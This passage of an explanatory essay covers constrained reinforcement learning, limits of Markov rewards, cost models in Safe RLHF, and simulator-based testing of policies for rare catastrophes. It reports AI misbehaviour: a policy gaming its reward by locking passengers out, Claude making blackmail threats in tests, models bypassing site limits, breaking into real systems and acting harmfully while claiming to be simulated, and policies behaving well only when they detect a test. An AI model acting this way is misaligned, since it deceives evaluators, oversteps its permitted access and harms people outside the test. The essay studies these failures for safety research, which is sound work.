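Suppose a regulator allows only one unacceptable sequence in 20,000, a limit of 0.00005, and the company can choose between policies at random at the start of each sequence. If it carries passengers with probability $a$ and parks otherwise, its expected reward is $0.40 + 0.50a$ and its risk is $0.0001a$. The best choice within the limit is half Carry and half Park, which earns 0.65. (Including Empty would not help, because it uses up the permitted risk 10,000 times faster than Carry does.)

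With a penalty in place of the limit, the mixture's expected reward is

$$0.40 + (0.50 - 0.0001c)\,a$$

For $c$ below 5,000, this is highest at $a = 1$, which has twice the permitted risk. For $c$ above 5,000, it is highest at $a = 0$, which carries nobody. At exactly 5,000, every mixture earns 0.40, including Carry on its own. So no penalty makes the half-and-half mixture the only optimal policy.

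No other reward function can make a random mixture of two options the only optimal policy either. The mixture's expected reward lies between those of the two options, so if the mixture is optimal, both options are too. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that an ordinary reward can single out any deterministic policy based on the current state, but not a random mixture.

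Szepesvári uses this fact to argue that maximising a reward with a penalty may not solve the constrained problem, even with the best penalty. Optimisation theory provides this penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, which is 5,000 in the fleet's case. The constrained optimum maximises the reward with this penalty, but so do some policies that break the limit.

A penalty $c$ lets a policy take any risk that earns enough reward to outweigh the expected penalty, while a constraint limits the risk itself to δ. If snow made accidents ten times more likely, Carry's risk would be 0.001 and the switch to Park would come at $c = 500$ instead of 5,000. A company using $c = 600$ would carry passengers all summer and park all winter. A company with a limit of 0.00005 would carry passengers half the time in summer and 5% of the time in winter, with the same risk in both seasons. Multiplying the reward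 by ten would also change the effect of $c$ but not of δ.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also points out that the weights matching a given set of limits depend on transition probabilities that the learner usually does not know. In its main example, no fixed weights work. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored areas, and as much of the rest as possible in a middle area. From the middle it can go to either monitored area, and from a monitored area it can stay or go back. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step gives each of the three areas exactly a third of the time. But for any fixed weighting, some deterministic policy is also optimal, and a deterministic policy always leaves the middle in the same direction, so it never reaches one of the monitored areas.

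They keep adjusting the weights while the robot operates, and give the policy the current weights as an input. The weight on a neglected area rises until the robot goes there. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting trajectories meet the constraints in the long run and come close to the best attainable reward. This is sensible for a robot that has neglected an area for a few minutes, but much less suitable for catastrophes, because the weight rises only after the system has failed to meet a constraint.

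Random policies can also be hard to defend. Szepesvári gives the example of driverless cars, where people will ask for accountability and explanations. If the company had to use one of its three deterministic policies, Park would be the best within the limit of 0.00005, and the company's expected reward would fall from 0.65 to 0.40. In general, even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

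### Using up the permitted risk

When the reward is wrong, a penalty can work better than a constraint. With the fleet's original reward, δ = 0.001 and mixing allowed, Carry uses only a tenth of the permitted risk, and Empty earns 0.05 more. The constrained optimum therefore locks passengers out in about 0.09% of sequences, which brings the total risk up to the limit. A penalty of 600 would prevent this, because it would far exceed the reward from each of those sequences.

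*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that actively break a constraint to reduce cost. In the simplest of its simulated environments, a controller that met a standard probability limit had an average cost of 16.38 on safe runs and 0.96 on unsafe ones. Its average over all runs was 9.84, which implies that about 42% of them were unsafe. The incentive to break the constraint would be the same under the smaller limit that a real catastrophe would require.

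The paper's remedy is to optimise only the performance of safe runs, so that failing at low cost no longer improves the controller's score. The average cost of unsafe runs then rose to 6.85, presumably because more of them were failed attempts to stay safe. The average cost of safe runs stayed about the same, at 16.23, and the overall average rose to 12.53. A similar change would work for the fleet. If unacceptable sequences received no reward, Empty would be worth 0, and mixing it with Carry would only reduce the expected reward.

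### What ordinary rewards cannot express

The fleet's reward scores whole sequences. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead use a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state contains only the agent's position.

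Another of their examples has two states with the same two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each. Suppose a robot paints two doors in turn, and people accept only one red and one blue door, in either order. Its total reward is the score for the first door's colour plus the score for the second door's colour. If red-blue and blue-red are both optimal, so are red-red and blue-blue, because the two pairs have the same combined reward and neither red-red nor blue-blue can exceed the maximum.

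These two limits disappear when the state records enough history. If the state includes the colour of the first door, the reward for the second door can depend on it. Likewise, the reward in the grid can depend on the first move if the state records it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore describes the result as a restriction on rewards that are Markov for the same state space.

The result is also less serious for alignment than it may appear, because Abel and colleagues' main criterion requires every acceptable policy to be optimal, whereas an aligned objective only has to exclude the unacceptable ones. A reward under which red-blue is the only optimum is aligned for a small enough ε, even though it doesn't reflect that blue-red would be just as good. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known finite world, or reports that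 there is none. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that is suitable in all of them.

Constraints can express some of the tasks that a single Markov reward cannot. In the two-door example, the constraints could require at least one red door and at least one blue one. Among deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones meet both requirements. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. The restriction to deterministic policies matters here because a robot that tossed a coin to decide whether to paint both doors red or both blue would average one of each, and so meet both requirements on average.

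Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex world rarely finds the optimal one. They prove that an ordinary reward can represent a combination of several objectives only as a weighted sum. A constraint is not a weighted sum, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets it. Under the fleet's limit of 0.00005, a mixture of half Carry and half Park is better than Park alone, but one with 60% Carry is worse because it breaks the limit. As the share of Carry grows, the mixture rises in the ranking and then suddenly drops, whereas its expected reward can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same.

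Recording history does not remove this limit, because the fleet's reward already covered the whole sequence, and no single sequence contains information about how often the others go wrong.

Including history in the state does help to express risk aversion. In Skalse and Abate's example, one policy reliably earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second averages 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the first. Rewarding the square root of the total would capture this preference, since the policies would then be worth about 2.24 and 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can apply this kind of transformation to the totals of all possible trajectories, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. They note that the limit can disappear in a tree-shaped world, where each state has only one possible past. Recording the full history in the state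 creates such a world, so the reward can depend on the total earned so far.

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" depends on what the system *could* do, which a record of what it did does not show. A designer who knows which states are dead ends can write a suitable reward for any one world, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every world unless the instruction does not actually depend on the world. Such instructions can help prevent catastrophes. A system that avoids every state one step away from disaster has some margin if its model of the world is slightly wrong, while a system that avoids only the disaster has none.

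### The severity of a catastrophe

A limit on probability treats all rejected sequences alike, however severe they are. In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes simulating a policy in many worlds and limiting both how often it breaks its constraints and its average loss in the worst few per cent of runs. Policies that meet both limits are then compared on expected utility. Duffey treats alignment as a property of the policy's behaviour and expects institutions to choose the limits.

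Marklund and colleagues do grade severity. Their degree η measures how far performance falls from the baseline value (no system deployed) towards the orthogonal value (events unrelated to people's preferences). They rejected two reference points that are used more often, the best and worst possible results. A system can fall short of the best result and still leave people better off. The worst result is what a capable and malicious system would bring about, but the usual concern is a system that does damage as a by-product of pursuing something else.

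What makes up the baseline value also matters. In their grid, where the orthogonal value is 0, about 4.1 of the baseline value of 7.8 comes from remaining in today's state forever, and the other 3.7 from improvements people would go on to make. A system that froze the world in its current state would therefore be about 0.47-catastrophic even though it had destroyed nothing, and a yes-or-no verifier that checked only for damage would accept it.

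The scale requires the baseline value to exceed the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases, because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings. They acknowledge contrived exceptions, such as a world that starts out terrible and that human activity makes worse.

One could also limit η. Since η depends on average performance, this would permit some rare disasters that a limit of δ rules out. However, a verifier that rejects both a broken vase and a ruined city does not distinguish between them.

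Averaging over the policies that a design process might produce can also conceal a bad one. Suppose a process has an 80% chance of producing a policy worth 10 and a 20% chance of producing one worth 2. Its average performance is 8.4, which is above the baseline, so the process is not catastrophic to any degree. On the same scale, the worse policy by itself would be 0.74-catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues' measure therefore suits a decision about whether to start a project. By deployment, the developer has one particular policy, and the quality of the others that the process might have produced is no longer relevant.

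### Separate reward and cost models

Some researchers who work on language models train them under a constraint on harmfulness. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people compare responses separately for helpfulness and for harmfulness. A reward model $r$ learns from the first set of comparisons, and a *cost model* $c$ from the second. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the training problem as

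$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where $c(x,y)$ is now the predicted harmfulness of a response and τ is the limit on its average. The middle term is the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy.

Training typically alternates between two steps, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes. The algorithm first improves the policy on a weighted combination of the objectives. It then raises the weight on any constraint the policy violates and lowers the weight, to a minimum of zero, on any constraint it meets comfortably.

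The fleet example suggests that such a weight could make the policy jump between extremes. Szepesvári observed this in a small two-action simulation whose constraint required the policy to choose one of the actions at least half the time. When the weight changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between always choosing that action and never choosing it.

The reference-policy penalty makes this less of a problem. Suppose the fleet's reference policy chose Carry and Park equally often and never chose Empty. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would carry passengers 73% of the time at a penalty of 4,000 per catastrophe, 50% at 5,000 and 27% at 6,000. At 5,000, the half-and-half mixture would be the only optimum, which no catastrophe penalty could achieve when the objective was expected reward alone.

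*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a constrained algorithm on Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. The researchers scored its responses with existing reward and cost models of 7 billion parameters each. The algorithm raised the weight on cost whenever the average cost exceeded the threshold. The scoring models were about a hundred times the size of the model being trained, an advantage that developers of the largest models cannot count on.

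The constraint in Safe RLHF limits the average cost, not the probability of a very harmful response. If 99% of responses have a cost of −1 and 1% are extremely harmful, with a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, so the policy still meets a limit of 0. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* cites two later methods with stricter constraints. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

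The paper's method, LARA, keeps the language model's weights frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response. The policy that users encounter is therefore the frozen model plus this adjustment, so testing the frozen model alone would test a different policy.

All these methods measure harm with a cost model, which is as much a proxy for human evaluation as the reward model is. If the policy learns to produce harmful responses that the cost model scores as low-cost, it can stay within its limit on predicted harm while the actual harm exceeds that limit.

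## Testing a policy in a simulator

A limit on the probability of catastrophe is useful only if someone can check whether a policy meets it. Testing the policy on real roads or real users could cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent. In the second half of their paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn from the reward function to the trained policy, which they judge by its behaviour in a simulator. They first narrow the definition of misalignment.

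### Harm that any technology can do

Suppose the driverless fleet's reward covers everything a good designer would consider, and the cars work as intended. Professional drivers then lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. If the alignment verifier rejects sequences that contain unrest, and unrest has a probability above δ, the reward is not an aligned objective. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard this as a fault in the definition. The same standard would make cattle farming and the combustion engine misaligned because they contribute to climate change, and a definition that classes every technology as misaligned cannot help anyone decide which AI systems to build.

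Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of misalignment. In *strategic* misalignment, the learner changes the distribution of states and actions in the world while optimising its reward, as when the fleet learns to lock out its passengers. In *agnostic* misalignment, that distribution stays fixed during optimisation and the harm comes later, as a side effect or through misuse. For example, Netflix's recommendation system learned viewers' preferences from existing records, and binge viewing became a habit only after its release. The researchers call systems of the second kind "safe", although they accept that agnostic harm can be catastrophic.

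A verifier that judged only traffic and the treatment of passengers would also not reject a sequence over unrest or drivers' job losses. A simulator that leaves out the labour market has much the same effect.

### Buffered environments

A *buffered environment* is a second decision process with the same possible observations and actions as the real one but its own set of states, $\hat{S}$. A function $\mu: S \to \hat{S}$ maps each real state to a simulated one. For the fleet, $\mu$ might keep the vehicles' positions and speeds and discard everything else. Each policy has two distributions, $P_\pi$ over real state sequences and $\hat{P}_\pi$ over simulated ones.

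A learner is *δ-non-strategic* if it learns in a buffered environment and its output policy produces a δ-aligned distribution there:

$$\hat{P}_\pi[R_a(\hat{s}) = 1] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is a simulated sequence. The condition contains neither a reward function nor an ε. Only the trained policy has to meet the condition, and it may do so even if the reward function is bad.

The definition sets no standard for how closely the simulator must match the world. In a simulator that contains only vehicles, the policy Empty looks ideal because the cars drive smoothly at the legal speed and never crash. A person watching would accept every sequence, so the learner would count as non-strategic. When the real cars locked their passengers out, the harm would count as agnostic. Yet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this failure to introduce the alignment problem. Whether a harm counts as strategic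 therefore depends partly on what the designers chose to simulate.

### Learning from fixed data

The first theorem is that learning from fixed data is non-strategic. Here, the system receives a stored set of examples, each with an input $x$ and a target $y$, and looks for a function $h$ whose outputs $h(x)$ have a low average error. Image classifiers learn this way, as do language models trained to predict missing words.

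The proof treats this as a decision process in which the state is the pair $(x, y)$, the observation is $x$, the action is $h(x)$, and the reward is minus the average error. The buffered environment draws pairs at random from the stored data, so their distribution does not depend on $h$. The verifier receives states without actions, so if the data are δ-aligned, every function the learner could choose passes.

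The theorem holds because the verifier has access only to what the learner cannot change. Suppose the data are photographs of skin lesions with correct diagnoses. A classifier that calls every melanoma harmless and a perfect classifier both pass, because the verifier never receives their answers. If the state recorded $h(x)$, different classifiers would produce different distributions and the proof would fail.

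While a system trains on stored data, its answers cannot affect which example comes next, so training cannot reinforce it for changing the world. The fleet has no such protection when it learns on real roads, because its actions affect the situations it meets next.

Even the weaker claim covers only one round of training. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that alter what they predict, such as a bank's forecasts of which borrowers will default. Borrowers with a high predicted risk pay more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a predicted risk of θ leads to an actual default rate of $0.3 + 0.5\theta$. Before the bank makes any predictions, θ is 0 and 30% of borrowers default. A model trained on those records predicts 0.3, and the default rate rises to 45%. A second model trained on the new records predicts 0.45, which raises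 the rate to 52.5%. Further retraining brings it towards 60%, twice the original rate, even though each model learned from fixed data, as the theorem requires.

If the bank predicts a 60% chance of default for everyone, its predictions are correct on average, with a mean squared error of 0.24. If it predicted certain default for everyone, 80% would default and the error would fall to 0.20. A learner scored on the outcomes of its own predictions would therefore do best by causing more borrowers to default. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that such an incentive can start to affect behaviour when an outer training loop selects among learners according to their performance over several rounds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn about a similar combination, in which a company builds a product from data, releases it and then improves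 it by reinforcement learning on real users. Their theorem doesn't cover the reinforcement learning stage.

Language models raise a further difficulty because training them to predict the next word of stored text meets the theorem's conditions, but developers then let them send messages and run programs. Outputs that the verifier could ignore during training now change the world. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic believes that blackmail threats its model Claude made in tests originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. The company says newer models no longer behave this way. If this explanation is right, the behaviour came from fixed data, and blackmail by an agent is neither a remote side effect nor misuse by a person. A verifier checking whether the data were aligned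 would have little reason to reject a novel about a villainous computer, since the novel itself harms nobody.

### How many sequences to check

For reinforcement learning in a simulator, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person who watches a simulated sequence can tell whether it is acceptable. Whether people can really do this is a separate problem. Given the assumption, their second theorem states how many sequences the person has to watch. If they accept all of at least

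$$m = \frac{\log(1/\nu)}{\delta}$$

independent sequences, then $\hat{P}_\pi$ is δ-aligned with confidence $1 - \nu$.

The proof is short. Let $p$ be the policy's true probability of producing an unacceptable sequence in the simulator. The probability that all $m$ sequences are acceptable is $(1-p)^m$. Since $1 - x \le e^{-x}$ for every $x$, a policy with $p > \delta$ passes with probability

$$(1-p)^m \le e^{-pm} \le e^{-\delta m} \le \nu$$

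The printed proof contains $e^x \le 1 - x$, which is false for every positive $x$. The argument makes no assumption about how the policy works or which reward produced it, whereas many earlier tests of a robot's values required the robot to be rational.

For 95% confidence, ν is 0.05 and log(1/ν) is about 3.0. The last column of the table allows for a developer who tests 100 candidate policies.

| Limit δ | Sequences for one policy | Sequences per policy for 100 candidates |
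|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 761 |
| 0.001 | 2,996 | 7,601 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.0 million | about 7.6 million |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the first figure only from 300 to 461 sequences, whereas dividing the limit δ by ten multiplies the number of sequences by ten. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the procedure computationally efficient. That is fair for the simulator but less so for the person, who would need about 50,000 hours to watch three million one-minute sequences.

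The last column is higher because a developer who tries many policies gives bad ones many chances to pass. If 100 candidates each had a risk just above 0.01, each would have nearly a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 sequences, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 99%. With $k$ candidates, the developer can divide the permitted error ν equally among them, which gives

$$m = \frac{\log(k/\nu)}{\delta}$$

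sequences for each. Every retrained version counts as another candidate. The formula also assumes that no candidate has trained on the scenarios in its own test, since a policy could learn to handle those and nothing else.

The 95% is the chance of catching a policy that exceeds the limit, not the chance that a policy that passes is within it. The second chance also depends on how common bad policies were before testing. Suppose a company trains 1,000 policies, of which 900 have a risk just above the limit and 100 have no risk. About 45 of the risky policies pass along with all 100 safe ones, so nearly a third of the policies that pass exceed the limit.

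A good policy can also fail the test. Carry's risk is a tenth of the limit δ = 0.001, but it has about a 26% chance of at least one rejection in 2,996 sequences. Allowing one rejection and testing 4,744 sequences gives the same 95% protection against bad policies and raises Carry's chance of passing to about 92%. Duffey recommends reporting a confidence interval for the probability of a violation. His default method, the bootstrap, resamples the observed results, so after 300 acceptances and no rejections it would put the risk at zero. The Clopper-Pearson method, which he suggests for small samples, gives a one-sided upper limit of about 1%, in agreement with the theorem.

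The simulator matters because a policy exactly at the limit would produce about three unacceptable sequences on average during the test, whatever δ is. These would hurt nobody in a simulator, but on real roads, a test to confirm that catastrophes were rarer than one in a million could cause three of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore say that training a reinforcement learning agent in the real world is not safe.

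Passing the test shows, with the stated confidence, that one policy is acceptable in one environment. It does not show that the reward is an aligned objective, which would require every ε-maximiser to be acceptable. Suppose training on the fleet's original reward stopped at Carry. Carry would probably pass, but Empty scores 0.05 higher under the same reward. Another training run, or more training of the same policy, could produce Empty, so the company would have to test again after either one.

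### What undecidability rules out

The theorem applies to any policy, which may seem to conflict with proofs that nobody can verify alignment in general. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives one such proof. In it, a judge is a program that approves or rejects each output of an AI system given its input. The question is whether a second program, $V$, could determine for every possible AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs.

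Suppose $V$ existed. A programmer could then write a system that runs $V$ on its own code, produces an output that the judge rejects if $V$ classifies it as aligned, and produces only approved outputs if $V$ classifies it as misaligned. $V$ would be wrong either way, so $V$ cannot exist. This is an instance of Rice's theorem, which covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover properties of the program's description, such as having at most 100 states.

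The result rules out a verification method that works for every program, but a particular system may still be verifiable. For example, a program that always gives the approved answer "no" is easy to verify, though it has little use. Melo and colleagues note that the problem becomes decidable for systems that always halt and take inputs of fixed length. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so one could in principle check every input. But with 300 bits of input there are about $10^{90}$ possible inputs, which is too many to check in practice.

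The preferred remedy is to build systems that are aligned by construction. For example, a system can run the judge on each of a model's outputs and replace anything the judge rejects with an answer it is known to approve. This system always satisfies the judge, provided that the model and the judge both halt. Agents run a language model in a loop that may never finish, so the guarantee can fail unless the number of steps has a fixed limit. The remedy also requires a program that judges correctly, and proxy rewards were used because such a program is hard to write. Approving each output separately may not be enough either, because a series of commands that each look harmless can produce a sequence of states that people would reject.

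Even where verification is decidable, it can be very slow. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists results of this kind, including a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and typical ones may be much easier. According to the same paper, narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, draws the much stronger conclusion that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the traditional engineering sense. In his framework, a policy is safe only if no possible input leads to catastrophe, a standard that few bridges or aircraft could meet.

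The sampling test avoids these obstacles because it solves an easier problem. It covers only sequences of limited length, allows a share δ of failures, and may pass a bad policy with probability ν. A tester could apply it even to the program that defeats $V$, with a time limit on each run, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

### Conditions the simulator leaves out

How much a passed test says about the real world depends on two conditions. A person has to give each real sequence the same verdict as its simulated version, which fails if μ discards the passengers. The simulator also has to give sequences roughly their real probabilities. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world assign to any set of simulated sequences, after μ has converted the real ones. If the verdicts agree, then

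$$P_\pi[\text{unacceptable}] \le \hat{P}_\pi[\text{unacceptable}] + d$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.02. A test that establishes a limit of 0.001 in the simulator then guarantees a limit of only 0.021 on the road. Running a thousand times as many simulated sequences would lower that only to about 0.02. To establish a very low limit on the road, the simulator's accuracy soon matters more than the number of tests.

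Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses conditions that are rare in tests and common in use. One of his examples is a driverless car whose test data contain little snow, sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. Suppose snow occurs in a share $a$ of tests and a share $b$ of real journeys, and raises the car's failure rate by $L$ if the car cannot handle it. A tester who samples $m$ tests at random and has to estimate the real failure rate will, in the worst case, have an average error of at least

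$$\frac{bL}{4}(1-a)^m$$

The proof compares two cars that behave identically except in snow. If no test contains snow, the tester cannot tell them apart. If snow appears in one test in 10,000, the customer always drives in snow, and the car may always crash in it, the average error after 300 tests is at least 0.24. The tester needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of encountering snow at least once.

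A tester who thinks of snow can simulate more of it. Srivastava also considers testers who choose their own inputs, and proves that no strategy helps much if the dangerous inputs follow no discernible pattern. However, the guaranteed error is then much smaller, because dangerous inputs scattered at random would also be rare in use. He uses a cryptographic construction with a secret key to make them common in use but undetectable in tests. This proves that tests of inputs and outputs alone cannot provide a general guarantee. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, which has no obvious reason to produce such a construction.

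### Estimating rare failures

Simulating dangerous conditions on purpose can also make rare failures cheaper to measure. Suppose one journey in 10,000 is snowy, and the cars crash on 1% of snowy journeys and never otherwise, for an overall risk of one in a million. A tester who samples ordinary journeys would need about ten million to observe ten crashes. A tester who simulates only snowy journeys would need about 1,000, and could then multiply the observed crash rate by 1/10,000. More generally,

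$$P[\text{failure}] = \sum_c P(c)\, P[\text{failure} \mid c]$$

where $c$ ranges over driving conditions. *Importance sampling* extends this idea by drawing sequences from any convenient distribution and weighting each by how much likelier it is in reality than in the test. The separate failure rates are also useful when the policy moves somewhere else. For the customer who always drives in snow, the risk is 1%.

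This method measures failures in conditions that someone suspected, but it does not reduce the number of sequences needed to rule out other failures. To show that the risk in clear weather is below one in a million, the tester still needs about three million accepted sequences.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. One is importance sampling, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal activity. In the small language models tested, importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods were better than ordinary sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each of a limited number of prompts is to produce a bad response, then uses the riskiest of these to predict the highest risk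 among up to 1,000 times as many prompts. This prediction is reliable only if the later prompts resemble the earlier ones.

Examining the inside of the model may help too. Srivastava calculates how many samples a tester needs when a probe can detect, imperfectly, the internal condition that triggers failures. To estimate the risk to within $\epsilon_R$ with confidence $1-\eta$, it is enough to have

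$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 \epsilon_R^2}\log\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples, where γ measures the quality of the probe. With γ = 0.8 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 62,000 samples for an accuracy of 0.05, but about 154 million for an accuracy of 0.001. The method also allows the tester to use samples from deployment, which are often unavailable before release.

### Policies that recognise a test

More tests eventually reveal the problem in the snow example, but they may never do so if the policy fails only when it detects that it is not in a test. A driving policy that behaved well whenever its camera images looked computer-generated could pass three million simulated journeys, and the theorem's conclusion about the simulator would be correct. A buffered environment must use the same observation format as the real one, but its observations need not look real.

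*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes such policies as depending on a hidden variable that distinguishes evaluation from deployment. The tester sees behaviour for only one value of that variable, so a policy that is always acceptable and one that is acceptable only in tests can give identical results. The paper cites experiments by Needham and colleagues in which language models distinguished evaluations from real use significantly more often than chance, even after the researchers removed explicit markers.

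Slight differences between tests and real use can matter. Suppose a system gives one response to each prompt, and even the best possible detector, given an equal mixture of test and real prompts, could classify only 55% correctly. The system's failure rates in tests and in use could still differ by up to 10 percentage points. To limit the possible difference to 0.1 points, the best detector must be right no more than 50.05% of the time. These figures are worst cases, because a system that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one.

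Upstox reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 openly considered, in its reasoning, whether a situation was part of training or a test. When it suspected either, it usually kept more closely to what safety rules expected of it. Anthropic called the effect moderate and thought it had not prevented the company from learning about important alignment issues, partly because the company also used interpretability tools and observed the model in pilot deployments.

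Santos-Grueiro tried to remove models' ability to recognise tests. In his method, a probe predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model is being tested, and training adjusts the model to make the probe fail. He applied this to two open models in which he had created context-dependent failures, such as writing insecure code after a trigger. The training suppressed the failures without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. However, in the insecure-code experiments the failures stopped even though the probe could still detect the trigger, and in some other experiments they returned as the training pressure increased. Even when the probe fails, the model may still hold the information in a form that this type of probe cannot detect.

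### Tests that reach the real world

Testing a policy in a simulator prevents real-world harm only if the policy's actions stay inside the simulator. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In some cases, the model worked around restrictions on what it could reach. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

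More serious incidents had occurred in cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left an evaluation environment connected to the internet, and that OpenAI had made a similar disclosure about its own models. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access, and they broke into real systems. These environments were not buffered in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' sense, although the testers believed they were.

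In another case, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. That is about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% for runs like these.

The September assessment also describes models that behaved badly while stating that they were in a simulation. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 said this repeatedly despite considerable evidence that the environment was real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs of this, the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after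 correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often they take such actions in that simulator. It could be much too high for the real world if they would stop there, or about right if they would convince themselves that the real environment was also simulated.

The rate of such failures also depends heavily on which runs one counts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the original four, which comprised seven runs. Those seven runs amount to about one in 69 million, compared with a rate of 80% for Mythos 5 in the replication. Most of the transcripts came from other kinds of task, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a badly isolated cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and they had never included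 a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted scope.

Anthropic has since added such exercises, but says that building evaluations representative of real use is still an open research problem. Cutting off the internet makes testing safer, but many deployed agents use the web, so an offline test omits some of what they will encounter and may be easier for them to recognise.

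## What a human verifier cannot see

The sampling test assumes that a person who watches a simulated sequence can tell whether it is acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the *human validator assumption* and expect it to hold only in narrow applications.

Their counterexample is a chatbot that a company keeps training after release, with a reward for making users happy. Suppose people tend to be happier when they are less intelligent. Training could then favour conversations that draw people into a carefree life and slowly lower their intelligence. Nobody measures this, so a generation might pass before anyone noticed. A simulator would not necessarily help, because simulated users' intelligence could affect their happiness without appearing in the record that the person checks. The researchers mention a theory that lead in pipes and pots made the rulers of ancient Rome less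 intelligent, which people proposed only centuries later.

Occasional oversights do limited damage to the sampling guarantee. Suppose a person misses a fixed share $f$ of unacceptable sequences. If the policy produces such sequences with probability $p$, the person rejects a sequence with probability $p(1-f)$. A passed test then supports only the limit

$$p \le \frac{\delta}{1-f}$$

If half of the harm goes unnoticed ($f = 0.5$), the limit doubles, and testing twice as many sequences brings it back to its original value. But if nobody ever notices a certain kind of harm, $f$ is 1 for that kind, and testing more sequences will never reveal it.

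A person could miss the chatbot's harm in several ways. If the record contains only happiness scores, it doesn't show the decline. If it contains twenty years of conversations, the decline is there, but a reader may never compare the early ones with the late ones. A reader who does notice that people's sentences have become simpler may mistake this for a sign that they are relaxed. A fuller record helps only with the first problem and can make the second worse, since there is more to read.

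More sensors may not help either if the system can tamper with them. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that tampered readings can look coherent because someone designed them to be. Sensor records of a catastrophe could then look like those of a success.

### Feedback based on observations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when people compare trajectories that they can only partly observe. The policy has access to the full state of the world. The person receives observations $O(\bar{s})$ and forms a belief $B$ about which state sequence produced them. If $G$ is the true return, a sequence appears to the person to be worth

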